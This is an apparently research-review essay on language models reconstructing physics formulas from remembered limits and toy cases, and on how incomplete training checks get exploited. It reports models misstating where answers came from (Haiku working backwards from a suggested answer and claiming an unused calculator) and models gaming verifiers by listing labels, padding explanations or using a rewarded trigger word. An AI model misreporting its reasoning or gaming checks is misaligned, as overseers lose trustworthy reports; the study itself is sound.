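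Special cases can supply an answer by ruling out alternatives. Here, two of them cut six options to two, much as conditions reduce the number of free coefficients in an ansatz. GPT-4.1's response has no derivation to support its answer, but it does not misreport where the answer came from, since GPT-4.1 wrote that the numerical tests "strongly support" it.

Sheng and colleagues used a separate AI judge to detect this flaw, which they call reasoning from toy cases. A solution fails the check only if special values are the sole basis for a general conclusion. A model may still use them to explore a problem, to check when equality holds or to show that an inequality fails. On average, 59.7% of a model's solutions failed, but only 6.5% of o3's did. The judge's labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 80 solutions.

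The 59.7% is a share of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so it does not measure how often toy cases supplied a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check 88.5% of the time but answered only 7% of the problems correctly, probably because a limit on output length cut its reasoning short. When Sheng and colleagues counted only correct answers whose steps passed all their checks, average accuracy fell from 43% to 5%.

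Symmetry can suggest an answer in the same way. Another problem asks for the largest possible value of $abc+bcd+cde+dea+eab$ when five positive numbers add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the answer 5, on the grounds that the expression stays the same when the letters rotate, so its maximum must occur when all five numbers are equal. The answer is correct, but the argument is invalid. The same argument would give 5 as the maximum of $ab+bc+cd+de+ea$, which has the same symmetry, but $a=b=2.4$ with the other three numbers equal to $1/15$ gives more than 5.76. Sheng and colleagues count o4-mini's error as a logical gap rather than a toy case. Under either label, o4-mini evaluated the expression at one convenient point without proving that the maximum occurs there.

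### Working backwards from a target

When Meadows and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of a derivation, it often worked backwards from that goal, but they could judge this only from the equations it wrote. Anthropic's researchers have since traced a model working backwards by examining its internal computation.

Much of a language model's computation happens in components called multi-layer perceptrons, whose internal activity is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with a more interpretable component that they had trained to approximate them. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable ideas, such as the number 4 or division by 5. For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which maps how the active features influence one another and the output.

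The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. One task required Haiku to find $\cos(23423)$ and multiply it by 5. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. When the prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, Haiku gave a cosine beginning with 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755. The graph shows that Haiku's value came from the 4 in the prompt and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since $4/5 = 0.8$. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that Claude "decides on the number that the calculation should end up at" and then finds steps that get there.

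Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer in the prompt, the chain of thought led to the new answer. When the task instead required $\sqrt{0.64}$, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the prompt suggested. When it had to find the difficult cosine without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and apparently guessed.

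The suspicious value of $I_0$ in Schwartz's December draft is exactly the required total divided by the factor that multiplies $I_0$, which matches Haiku's division. This resemblance makes it more plausible that the draft's value came from backward reasoning, but nobody has traced the computation that produced it.

The evidence from Haiku covers only a few prompts, which the researchers chose because the method worked on them and they already suspected what they would find. The graphs also leave out how the model selects which parts of the prompt to use, so they do not explain why Haiku relied on the suggested answer.

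### Hints and early decisions

Other experiments change the prompt without examining the model's internals. In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. In one test, the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct option in the same position. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations misrepresented the reasons for their answers.

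Later models vary in how often they acknowledge such influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews one study in which three reasoning models did so much more often than comparable models without extended reasoning. It also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A remembered limit resembles a helpful hint because it is true and points towards the right answer, so a model might use one without mentioning it. But DeepSeek-R1 may have solved some of the puzzles without relying on the hint, in which case it had nothing to disclose.

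A model can also determine its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They report that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often determine their answer before the chain of thought begins. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* similarly found that models from three families register each option's likelihood of being correct at the punctuation mark that follows it, before any reasoning.

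These results bear on process faithfulness but do not show where an early answer comes from. It could come from memory, a quick internal calculation or a guess.

### Why none of these tests involves physical limits

A hint usually gives the model a complete answer, but many different formulas can satisfy a single limit. In Haiku's case, the target and the factor of 5 left only one possible value for the cosine. A model that works from limits must also choose among the formulas that fit them, and no hint experiment tests how it would choose.

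Hints are also easier to control than known physical limits. A researcher can add a hint to a prompt, change it and see whether the answer changes too. But a model learns physical limits from many documents during training, and leaving them out of the question does not remove what it has learned.

The form of the answer also matters, because a probe for multiple-choice questions only has to identify which of a few listed options the model favours, while the answer to a physics derivation is a formula with no list to choose from.

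The inequality problems come closest, but they reverse what is known and unknown. GPT-4.1 was given both expressions, could evaluate them anywhere, and had to find only the relation between them. In a physics derivation, the expression itself is missing, and the model may remember its values only at the extremes. The instructions for the toy-case judge include flagging any solution that lets a variable tend to zero or infinity and draws a general conclusion from the result. However, Sheng and colleagues report one failure rate for all toy cases, so the share that involved such limits is unknown.

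## Familiar limiting formulas used outside their range

The simplest way for a model to substitute remembered asymptotics for a calculation is to use a formula outside the limit where it holds. Ran and colleagues tested for this error using 72 physical mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. For each problem, they worked out in advance the wrong number that the familiar formula would give, so they could tell when a wrong answer probably came from that formula.

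### Four versions of each problem

For each mechanism, Ran and colleagues used textbooks or research papers to identify a standard formula, the condition under which it fails and the formula that replaces it. Their example of carbon dioxide shows how the two formulas compare. Let $C_0$ be the starting concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm) and $C$ the new one. In watts per square metre, the linear and logarithmic formulas for the radiative forcing are

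$$F_{\text{lin}} = 5.35\,\frac{C - C_0}{C_0}, \qquad F_{\text{log}} = 5.35\,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

For a rise to 285 ppm, the linear formula gives 0.096 and the logarithmic one gives 0.095, so either is adequate. For a doubling to 560 ppm, they give 5.35 and $5.35 \times 0.693 = 3.71$. The linear result is 44% too high because it applies the rate at 280 ppm throughout, although each additional ppm has less effect than the one before. A second doubling would add another 3.71 under the logarithmic formula but 10.7 under the linear one.

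Each problem came in four closely matched versions:

- an inside version, where the standard formula holds, such as a small rise in carbon dioxide;
- an outside version, where it fails, such as a doubling;
- the outside version with a warning that the standard treatment does not hold;
- the outside version with a sentence stating the correct formula.

The standard and correct answers had to agree within 2% in the inside version and differ by at least 15% in the outside one. Models answered by writing a program, which the researchers ran, and an answer counted as correct if it came within 5% of the right value. These are some of the other mechanisms:

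| Standard formula | Where it fails | Its value in one example | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a spectral line proportional to pressure | Low pressure | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |
| Stokes's law for the speed of a settling particle | Particles nearly as small as the distance air molecules travel between collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Vapour pressure over flat water | Droplets a few nanometres in radius | 9.35 hPa | 11.7 hPa |
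| Snowmelt from the energy supplied and the heat of melting | Snow that must first warm to 0 °C | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models, most of them both with and without thinking (writing a long chain of thought before answering), for a total of 16 configurations. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the outside versions than on the inside ones. With thinking off, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model, scored 28 points lower on the outside versions.

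Between 32% and 69% of the open models' wrong answers to the outside versions were within 2% of the value from the inapplicable formula. For DeepSeek the share was 46%. Arithmetic slips would rarely land in such a narrow range, so this is good evidence that many of the answers came from a remembered formula. The study provides stronger evidence about where answers come from than the transcripts of physics calculations, because the researchers predicted the wrong values before they saw the responses.

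The outside versions might simply have been harder, so Ran and colleagues also compared two kinds of change to textbook problems. Some made the usual method invalid, and others altered a geometric detail but left the method usable. On a fresh set of problems, accuracy fell 12.7 points more when the method became invalid than when it stayed usable, though the size of the effect is uncertain (95% interval, 4 to 21 points). Models also tended to fail on the same mechanisms. For seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the inside version failed the outside one. One of the seven was the forcing from methane, which grows with the square root of its concentration.

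### Rejecting a formula and using it anyway

The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points of accuracy, which suggests that overlooking the change in conditions doesn't fully explain the error. Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, bringing accuracy on problems outside the familiar formula's range to between 8 points below and 14 points above accuracy on problems within it.

In a separate test on 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek solved 23% of the outside problems without help. It solved 54% when given a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% when given only the right formula. It could therefore do the calculations, but had trouble finding the right formula and choosing it over the others.

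Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek to state, alongside its answer, whether the standard formula was valid. It judged the formula invalid for 32% of the problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside it, so its judgement carried some information. Yet when it got an outside problem wrong, it gave the standard formula's value about equally often whether it had judged the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%).

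This comparison leaves out correct answers, so it does not show whether rejecting the formula ever led DeepSeek to a better one. In another test, however, the researchers had models judge the formula first and, if they rejected it, reminded them of that when they solved the problem. This changed overall accuracy by less than one point. Asking models to recall relevant formulas before solving a problem raised accuracy by 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B but had no clear effect on the smaller Qwen3-8B.

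The model probably used the standard formula because it had no alternative available. Ran and colleagues could not tell whether it had never learned the right formula or had failed to retrieve it. The task also required a number and gave no credit for declining, so guessing was the best option even for a model that could detect that it lacked the right formula.

### Thinking and stronger models

All the DeepSeek results so far were with thinking off. Ran and colleagues also tested frontier models on 46 "regime traps", textbook problems with one condition changed so that the usual method no longer applied. Turning thinking on raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 57% to 97% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 78% to 99%. With thinking on, both models did at least as well on the traps as on the original problems.

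The researchers did not run either model with thinking on the 72 mechanisms, though, and thinking did not reliably help the open models there. It reduced Gemma 4 31B's loss of accuracy outside the formula's range from 28 points to 13, but increased Qwen3-8B's from 31 to 53.

The earlier study *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of traps. Across nine configurations, models solved only 42% of the traps that pushed an approximation beyond its range, the lowest rate of the six types. On the clearest of these traps, seven configurations returned the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted. But across all six types, the best configuration failed only 3% of the traps whose original problems it could solve, while the worst failed 36%.

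The same study describes a problem about how pollution from a chimney spreads on an overcast night, which required a set of coefficients named after Turner. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 produced a response that cited Turner's coefficients but used a different set, named after Briggs, in the calculation. This resembles reconstruction presented as derivation in that the text misstates where the numbers came from. But GPT-5.5 substituted one established set for another rather than building a formula to fit limits.

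On the same problem, an open Qwen model invented a formula for the sideways spread of the plume. Briggs's formula gives the spread in metres at a distance of $x$ metres as $0.08x/\sqrt{1+0.0001x}$, but the model used $0.08x^{0.9}$. The correct formula approaches $0.08x$ at short distances and $8\sqrt{x}$ at long ones, and the invented one has neither form. At one kilometre it gives 40 metres instead of 76. The model seems to have remembered the leading factor and made up the rest, so an invented formula does not necessarily fit the limits.

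Newer models still misapply results occasionally. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks and repair or exclude the faulty questions, after which the best models nearly solved most of the benchmarks. The researchers then examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. One recurring error was using a valid result outside its scope. On a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times. On a question about a quantity called the spectral action, three attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculated a related but different quantity.

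GPT-5.6-Sol also missed a limiting case that would have shown its answer was wrong. In all four attempts, it accepted a claim that a material was superconducting, but the question's conditions included the limit in which electrons cannot move between sites, where superconductivity is impossible. Ansari and colleagues do not report how many of the 45 questions involved each kind of fault.

### What training repaired

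Ran and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could correct the misuse of formulas. They trained Qwen3-8B on 190 atmospheric science problems. Accuracy rose by 24 points on similar problems it had not seen, and by 19 points on problems from hydrology, ecology and other environmental sciences. Training with random rewards produced no comparable improvement, so the gains depended on rewarding correct answers.

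These averages do not show which formulas the model learned to use. The researchers therefore split 70 of the mechanisms into two groups, trained models on one group and tested them on both. On mechanisms it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the outside problems rose by only 2 to 9 points. On those it had trained on, success depended largely on whether it could already solve some of the problems. Before training, it gave no correct answers in 1,280 attempts on each of 14 mechanisms. After RLVR, it still failed on 13 of them under every version of the reward. Qwen3.5-9B had five such mechanisms before training and learned two of them.

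The method of training helps explain this limit. Training strengthens whichever of the model's eight programs for a problem score better than the group average. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to strengthen. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt produces a group containing both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8.$$

This is about 4% when $p = 0.5\%$ and 57% when $p = 10\%$. Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms where it started below 0.5%, and all ten where it started above 10%. Some of its rare early successes were also false positives, since only about half of those programs still gave the right answer when rerun with new numbers.

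A few worked examples before RLVR could help a model learn mechanisms that RLVR alone had not taught it. Ran and colleagues chose 17 such mechanisms for Qwen3-8B and randomly assigned each zero, one, two or four examples in each of two training runs. Each example was a correct program that the model had written when given the formula. The model trained on these programs and then went through RLVR as before. It learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without. With one example, accuracy was 3% after training on the programs and 55% after RLVR, so RLVR could improve on even a low initial accuracy. A smaller repeat with another model pointed in the same direction, but its result was too uncertain to meet the researchers' criterion.

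Training on a sentence that stated the formula had no clear effect. But guidance from a copy of Qwen3-8B with the formula in its prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 71% on seven mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved. When the copy's prompt contained no formula, or the formula for a different mechanism, accuracy stayed at 0%.

### The errors that remained

After RLVR, the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that matched the standard formula's value rose from 29.8% to 74.5% on the problems outside the formula's range that it had trained on. After guidance from the copy of the model that had the formula, the share was 16.1%.

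Ran and colleagues caution that these percentages cover different sets of errors, because training had removed many of the original ones. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers, 30 of which match the standard formula. If training corrects 60 of the other 70 and none of these 30, the matching share rises from 30% to 75%, although the model uses the standard formula no more often than before. The rise therefore does not show that RLVR taught the model to misuse formulas.

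It could still have done so for some mechanisms. Training also included problems inside the formula's range, where using the standard formula earns the reward, and the model became much better at solving them. A model that had made scattered errors might have learned to apply the formula correctly there and then used it outside its range as well. On mechanisms the model had not trained on, the share of errors matching the formula rose by about 20 points, with no such rise under random rewards. But this comparison also involves different sets of errors before and after training. After training, the wrong answers were typically closer to the correct value, which could make them harder to spot.

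Training for correct answers did not improve the models' judgement of when a formula applies. On the mechanisms they had learned, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B became somewhat worse at saying whether a problem fell inside or outside a formula's range when asked. Ran and colleagues also could not tell whether the models had learned when to switch formulas or had adopted one general formula for both ranges. For example, the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide gives the right answer for both a small increase and a doubling.

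### Strong-prior errors

Models can also substitute familiar results for correct calculations in problems that don't involve a formula's range. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) modified 279 difficult mathematics problems and traced many of the models' errors to memorised techniques that no longer suited the question. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that override an unusual instruction and follow a conventional line of reasoning instead.

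The strong-prior errors on QFT-Bench are similar. Liu and colleagues put an error in this category if the model used a familiar result but would have answered correctly if it had kept to the question's definitions or its own derivation.

In one case, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 derived the right answer and then changed it. The question concerned a theory in which a parameter $\theta$ lets magnetic charge contribute to electric charge, and it asked for the conserved charge associated with a specified transformation of the fields. Kimi-K3 obtained the reference answer,

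$$\frac{Q}{e} + \frac{\theta e g}{8\pi^2},$$

where $e$ is the coupling and the question defines $Q$ and $g$ in terms of the electric and magnetic fields. It then multiplied this by $e$ to get $Q + \theta e^2 g/8\pi^2$, the conventional form, in which the first term is the ordinary electric charge. But the specified transformation had already fixed the overall factor, so the new answer was wrong. A limit check against the textbook result would have approved the change, because at $\theta = 0$ the rescaled answer reduces to the familiar $Q$ and the correct one to $Q/e$.

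Kimi-K3's written steps support the correct formula, but its answer departs from them by adopting the conventional normalisation. This change is explicit in the response and is not presented as part of the derivation. A reconstruction presented as a derivation would have no correct calculation before the stated answer.

Strong-prior errors make up 23% of the failures among the higher-scoring half of the models and 13% among the rest, because the stronger models have eliminated a larger proportion of their other errors. Going by the published scores, the higher-scoring models made fewer than 20 strong-prior errors in total, and the others made about 60. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, classified the errors, and the published human check did not cover this classification.

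### One limit or two

Checking a formula at the other limit catches a misapplied limiting formula, but not a formula reconstructed from both limits. One example is the width of a spectral line, the narrow band of frequencies at which a gas absorbs light. Collisions between molecules give the line a width $L$, proportional to pressure, and the molecules' motion gives it a width $D$, which does not depend on pressure. The total width is close to $L$ at high pressure and to $D$ at low pressure.

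If a model uses $L$ at every pressure, its predicted width vanishes as the pressure falls to zero. Checking that limit exposes the error, because moving molecules still broaden the line. But a model could also combine the two limits as $L + D$ or $\sqrt{L^2 + D^2}$, and either formula would pass both limit checks. When $L$ and $D$ are equal, the correct width is about $1.64L$. The first formula gives $2L$, 22% too high, and the second gives $1.41L$, 14% too low.

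Ran and colleagues designed their problems to detect the misuse of one limiting formula, so a formula reconstructed from two limits could go undetected. In their low-pressure example, $L$ is 0.415 MHz and the correct width is 18.0 MHz. Both invented formulas give widths within 2% of that, so they would be marked correct under the 5% tolerance. The 31% to 68% of wrong answers that did not match the standard formula could include some from reconstructed formulas, but the researchers did not classify those answers by formula.

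## How rewarding limit checks could teach the behaviour

If a training program tested formulas for the width of a spectral line only at high and low pressure, it would fully reward the invented formula $L + D$. A model trained this way could learn that fitting the limits is enough. No published training run found so far has used limit checks as a reward, so this is a prediction. The evidence for and against it comes from experiments with other incomplete checks.

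### Two routes to a formula

Limit checks are an attractive reward for research problems, because a program can apply them without having the full answer. The argument that this reward would teach reconstruction runs as follows:

1. A limit check tests only the formula, so a derived formula and a reconstructed one earn the same reward if both pass.
2. A model that chooses a formula to fit the limits will usually pass. A model that attempts a derivation can go wrong at any step, and the resulting formula may then fail.
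3. The harder the derivation, the larger the gap between these pass rates.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so on hard problems it shifts the model from deriving towards reconstructing.

A stylised model shows how quickly this could happen. Let $q_n$ be the share of attempts in which the model reconstructs after $n$ updates. Let $p_R$ and $p_D$ be the probabilities that a reconstructed and a derived formula pass the check. Each update changes the log-odds of reconstruction by the step size $\eta$ times the difference in pass rates:

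$$\ln\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}} = \ln\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} + \eta\,(p_R - p_D).$$

With $p_R = 0.9$, $p_D = 0.2$, $\eta = 1$ and a starting share of 10%, each update multiplies the odds of reconstruction by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. Suppose we add an interior check that only correct formulas pass, and it cuts the pass rate of reconstruction to 0.1 but leaves that of derivation at 0.2. The odds of reconstruction then shrink by about 10% per update.

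| Updates | Reconstruction share, limit checks only | Average reward, limit checks only | Correct formulas, limit checks only | Reconstruction share with interior check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 48% | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 14% | 7% |

With limit checks alone, the average reward more than doubles while the share of correct formulas falls from 19% to 14%. A developer who monitored only the reward would think the model was getting better at physics.

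The speed depends on the starting share and on the step size, which is arbitrary here. Reconstruction would take four updates to exceed one half from a share of 10%, and ten from 0.1%. With $\eta = 0.1$ instead, it would need 30 updates to go from 10% to 48%. The direction depends only on which route passes more often.

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model would limit the shift. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and applies to the choice of route, the log-odds stop rising once they have increased by $(p_R - p_D)/\beta$. In this example, the share would settle at 31% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% for $\beta = 0.1$.

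The calculation also holds the pass rates fixed, although training might improve the model's derivations. It treats the routes as separate, but a model can derive part of a formula and fit the rest.

### Limit checks and reference answers

A model can pass limit checks with a wrong formula, as the rival formulas for the oscillator showed, and be rewarded for it. If the reward instead depends on matching a reference answer, only correct formulas earn it, but they do so even when the written steps don't support the answer.

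Under a reference-answer reward, $p_R$ is the probability that a reconstructed formula is correct. That probability would be low for the oscillator but could be close to 1 for the central charge, which two remembered values determine. If reconstruction gave the correct formula 60% of the time and derivation 20%, the share of reconstruction would rise from 10% to 35% in four updates. The model would give more correct answers, but a larger proportion of them would lack support.

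In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. One common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts. That would include these unsupported answers.

No experiment has measured this effect for physics formulas. Ran and colleagues found a rise in formula-matching errors after RLVR, but this is inconclusive because training also changed which errors remained.

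### Shortcuts learned from an incomplete check

The experiment closest to the prediction used logic puzzles about trains. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One checking program tested only whether the answer gave every train in the puzzle the right label. A model could pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name.

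A stricter program renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because its names no longer appear.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, for about 500 steps each, one with the label check and the other with a stricter check, and kept everything else the same. They scored the answers from both runs under both checks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the run with the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

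The two-route model predicts this result when an easy route passes the same check as the intended one. A list of trains is right for the cases tested but useless elsewhere, much as a reconstructed formula can be right at its limits and wrong between them. Renaming the trains can expose such a list, just as checking between the limits can expose a wrong formula.

Listing labels is easier than reconstructing a formula, though. The puzzle states every label the program will test, so the model only has to copy them. To reconstruct a formula, a model has to remember the limits and find an expression that joins them. The experiment also had only one run per check, on one small model and one kind of puzzle.

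Helff and colleagues also counted shortcuts in existing models, using 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. They found 40 shortcuts at the ten easiest levels and 458 at the ten hardest, which fits the claim that models gain most from shortcuts when the intended route is hard. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano took a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. Models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR took none, but that classification is presumed for OpenAI's models, and the models differ in many other ways. It is more informative to compare two models from the same family. Olmo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer RLVR training, took 13.

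In one answer, GPT-5 presented its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has this named car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal shortcuts. But the puzzle asked for a rule, so GPT-5 may simply have put its list in the requested format.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, examined how training affects the reasons a model gives. Their model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role. With ten features there were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision. The researchers could therefore calculate a true score for every explanation, which rewarded naming the features that mattered and penalised naming others. They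 trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on various flawed scores while tracking the true score.

One flawed score measured only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features can't lower this score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when three determined the decision. On 96 test cases, the flawed score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

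A good explanation has to pass the sufficiency test, just as a correct formula has to pass its limit checks, but a bad answer can pass either one. Here, training moved the model towards worse answers that still passed. The answers got worse in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the decline varied, and the researchers could not explain why.

Another flawed score checked only whether the model stated the right decision, similar to a reward for matching a reference answer. Almost every attempt passed from the start, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.714, about where it began, so rewarding the answer alone neither improved the reasons nor clearly damaged them. Because correct answers would be rarer on hard physics problems, attempts would keep earning different rewards, and the effect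 could be larger.

### An incomplete check that taught no shortcut

Models don't always learn to exploit an incomplete check. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One group of runs used the tests that came with a standard set of tasks, about three per task, while the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The runs were otherwise identical, and Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

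The short tests accepted many programs that the longer ones rejected, which inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. Yet on new tasks, the models trained on the short tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the longer tests (90% interval, from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher). This comparison used five pairs of 400-step runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B.

The rate of wrongly rewarded programs also stayed flat after the first few steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. About half of these programs were wrong, and the other half had failed the longer tests for other reasons, such as faults in the tests. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before this training. Zhang concludes that the short tests probably rewarded mistakes the models were already making, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests.

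Helff's and Zhang's results are compatible if training strengthens a shortcut only when it works across many problems. In Helff's study, listing the trains works on every puzzle. In Zhang's, the wrong programs looked like genuine attempts to solve the problem, and all 55 in the largest category were different, so training had no common method to strengthen.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their wider survey that the damage depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the error. Their clearest example is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted errors in the checking of arithmetic problems. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate check. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

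The two-route model can explain this, because a trigger that is rewarded 50% of the time does worse than honest arithmetic once the arithmetic succeeds more often than that. The survey also reports that the damage tracked the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. In the two-route model, a small share $q$ likewise grows at first in proportion to $q(p_R - p_D)$.

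Reconstruction shares features with both Helff's lists and Zhang's wrong programs. A model can try it on almost any problem by looking for an expression that joins the known limits, but each problem needs a different expression, and some limits are hard to satisfy. Whether training would strengthen this general method probably depends on how often the model already uses it, which nobody has measured.

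### What physics training has rewarded

Published methods for training models on physics mostly reward correct answers. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 problems. The model had to write its final formula as a short program. A grader ran this program and a reference program on the same inputs, typically five, and gave a reward of 1 only if every pair of outputs agreed to within $10^{-6}$.

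For a formula with a continuous variable, the inputs were spread over the physically meaningful range. The reward therefore included checks between the limits, so a formula that was right only at its limits would almost certainly fail. Accuracy on new problems of the same difficulty rose from 39.4% to 54.1%. On TPBench, a separate set of theoretical physics problems written by people, it rose from 25.7% to 31.4%.

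The reward did not depend on the derivation. Many of the problems gave the form of the answer and asked only for missing coefficients or exponents, which a model could sometimes find from memory or from a special case, without a full calculation. In the easiest test set, 54 of the 80 problems were of this type.

Woodward and colleagues also studied how the model's errors changed, but only in attempts that gave a wrong answer. On the 20 problems that improved most, wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480, and those that remained contained fewer factual errors. The researchers did not examine whether the correct answers were supported. Correct attempts grew from an average of 3,594 to 5,399 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and included more self-correction. If the model were learning to skip the calculation, one would expect shorter attempts with less self-correction.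 However, the trained model also solved harder problems, which may need more text.

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) has the published reward closest to a limit check. The paper trained a model with 8 billion parameters on olympiad-style problems. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other added small bonuses for a boxed answer, recognisable units and well-formed fractions, and a penalty for violating conservation of energy or momentum.

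The simple reward did better on three of four sets of open-ended problems, by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points, and the two rewards roughly tied on the fourth. Yang did only one run with each reward and didn't test the bonuses separately.

In Yang's worked example, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons. An attempt that gives 42.0, with units and a neat fraction, scores 0.45, while one that gives 19.8, with units but no fraction, scores only 0.25, even though it is off by just over 1%. All correct answers score the maximum of 1, so the bonuses affect only how wrong answers are ranked.

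The bonus for units also checked only that the program recognised every unit in the response, not that the two sides of an equation had the same dimensions. Yang's results therefore show that rewarding surface features can be worse than rewarding the answer alone, but leave open what effect a proper test of dimensions, symmetry or limits would have.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) compared two rewards for writing programs that solve differential equations. One rewarded any valid program, and the other also considered the solution's accuracy. On familiar kinds of equation, the model trained only for validity produced an acceptable solution on 58% of single attempts, compared with 71% for the model also trained for accuracy. On new kinds, the figures were 3% and 10%. Training with an easy check can therefore leave a model less accurate than training with a stricter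 one, but the comparison doesn't show that either model learned a shortcut.

These are all academic projects. Woodward and colleagues point out that most commercial developers don't publish their training data or exact methods, so a company could already be using limit checks as a reward without anyone outside knowing.

### Filters and partial credit

A developer could use limit checks as a filter rather than as the whole reward. A formula that failed a check would earn nothing, and one that passed would still have to match a reference answer or data. Since passing the checks alone would earn no reward, the argument that training on them teaches reconstruction would largely no longer apply.

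Two systems that learn to find equations from data use physical constraints in roughly this way. *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to a dimensionally inconsistent formula. Otherwise the reward depends on how closely the formula resembles the true one and how well it fits the data. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) instead penalises physical inconsistency only once a formula fits the data well enough. In both systems, the model's stated task is to fit a formula to data, so there is no derivation for it to misrepresent.

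Partial credit is riskier than a filter, even when the credit is small. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, but four pass the limit checks and earn a bonus of 0.1. The average and the spread are both 0.05, so those four attempts score $+1$ and the others $-1$. Four correct answers and four wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0, would get the same scores, so the small bonus is as strong a signal within that group as a correct answer would be.

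Groups like this are common on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. With the bonus, these otherwise uninformative groups train the model to satisfy the limits.

A filter also needs something besides limits to compare the formula with, such as a reference answer or numerical data. For research problems without either, a developer may have little more than limit checks, and the two-route argument applies in full.

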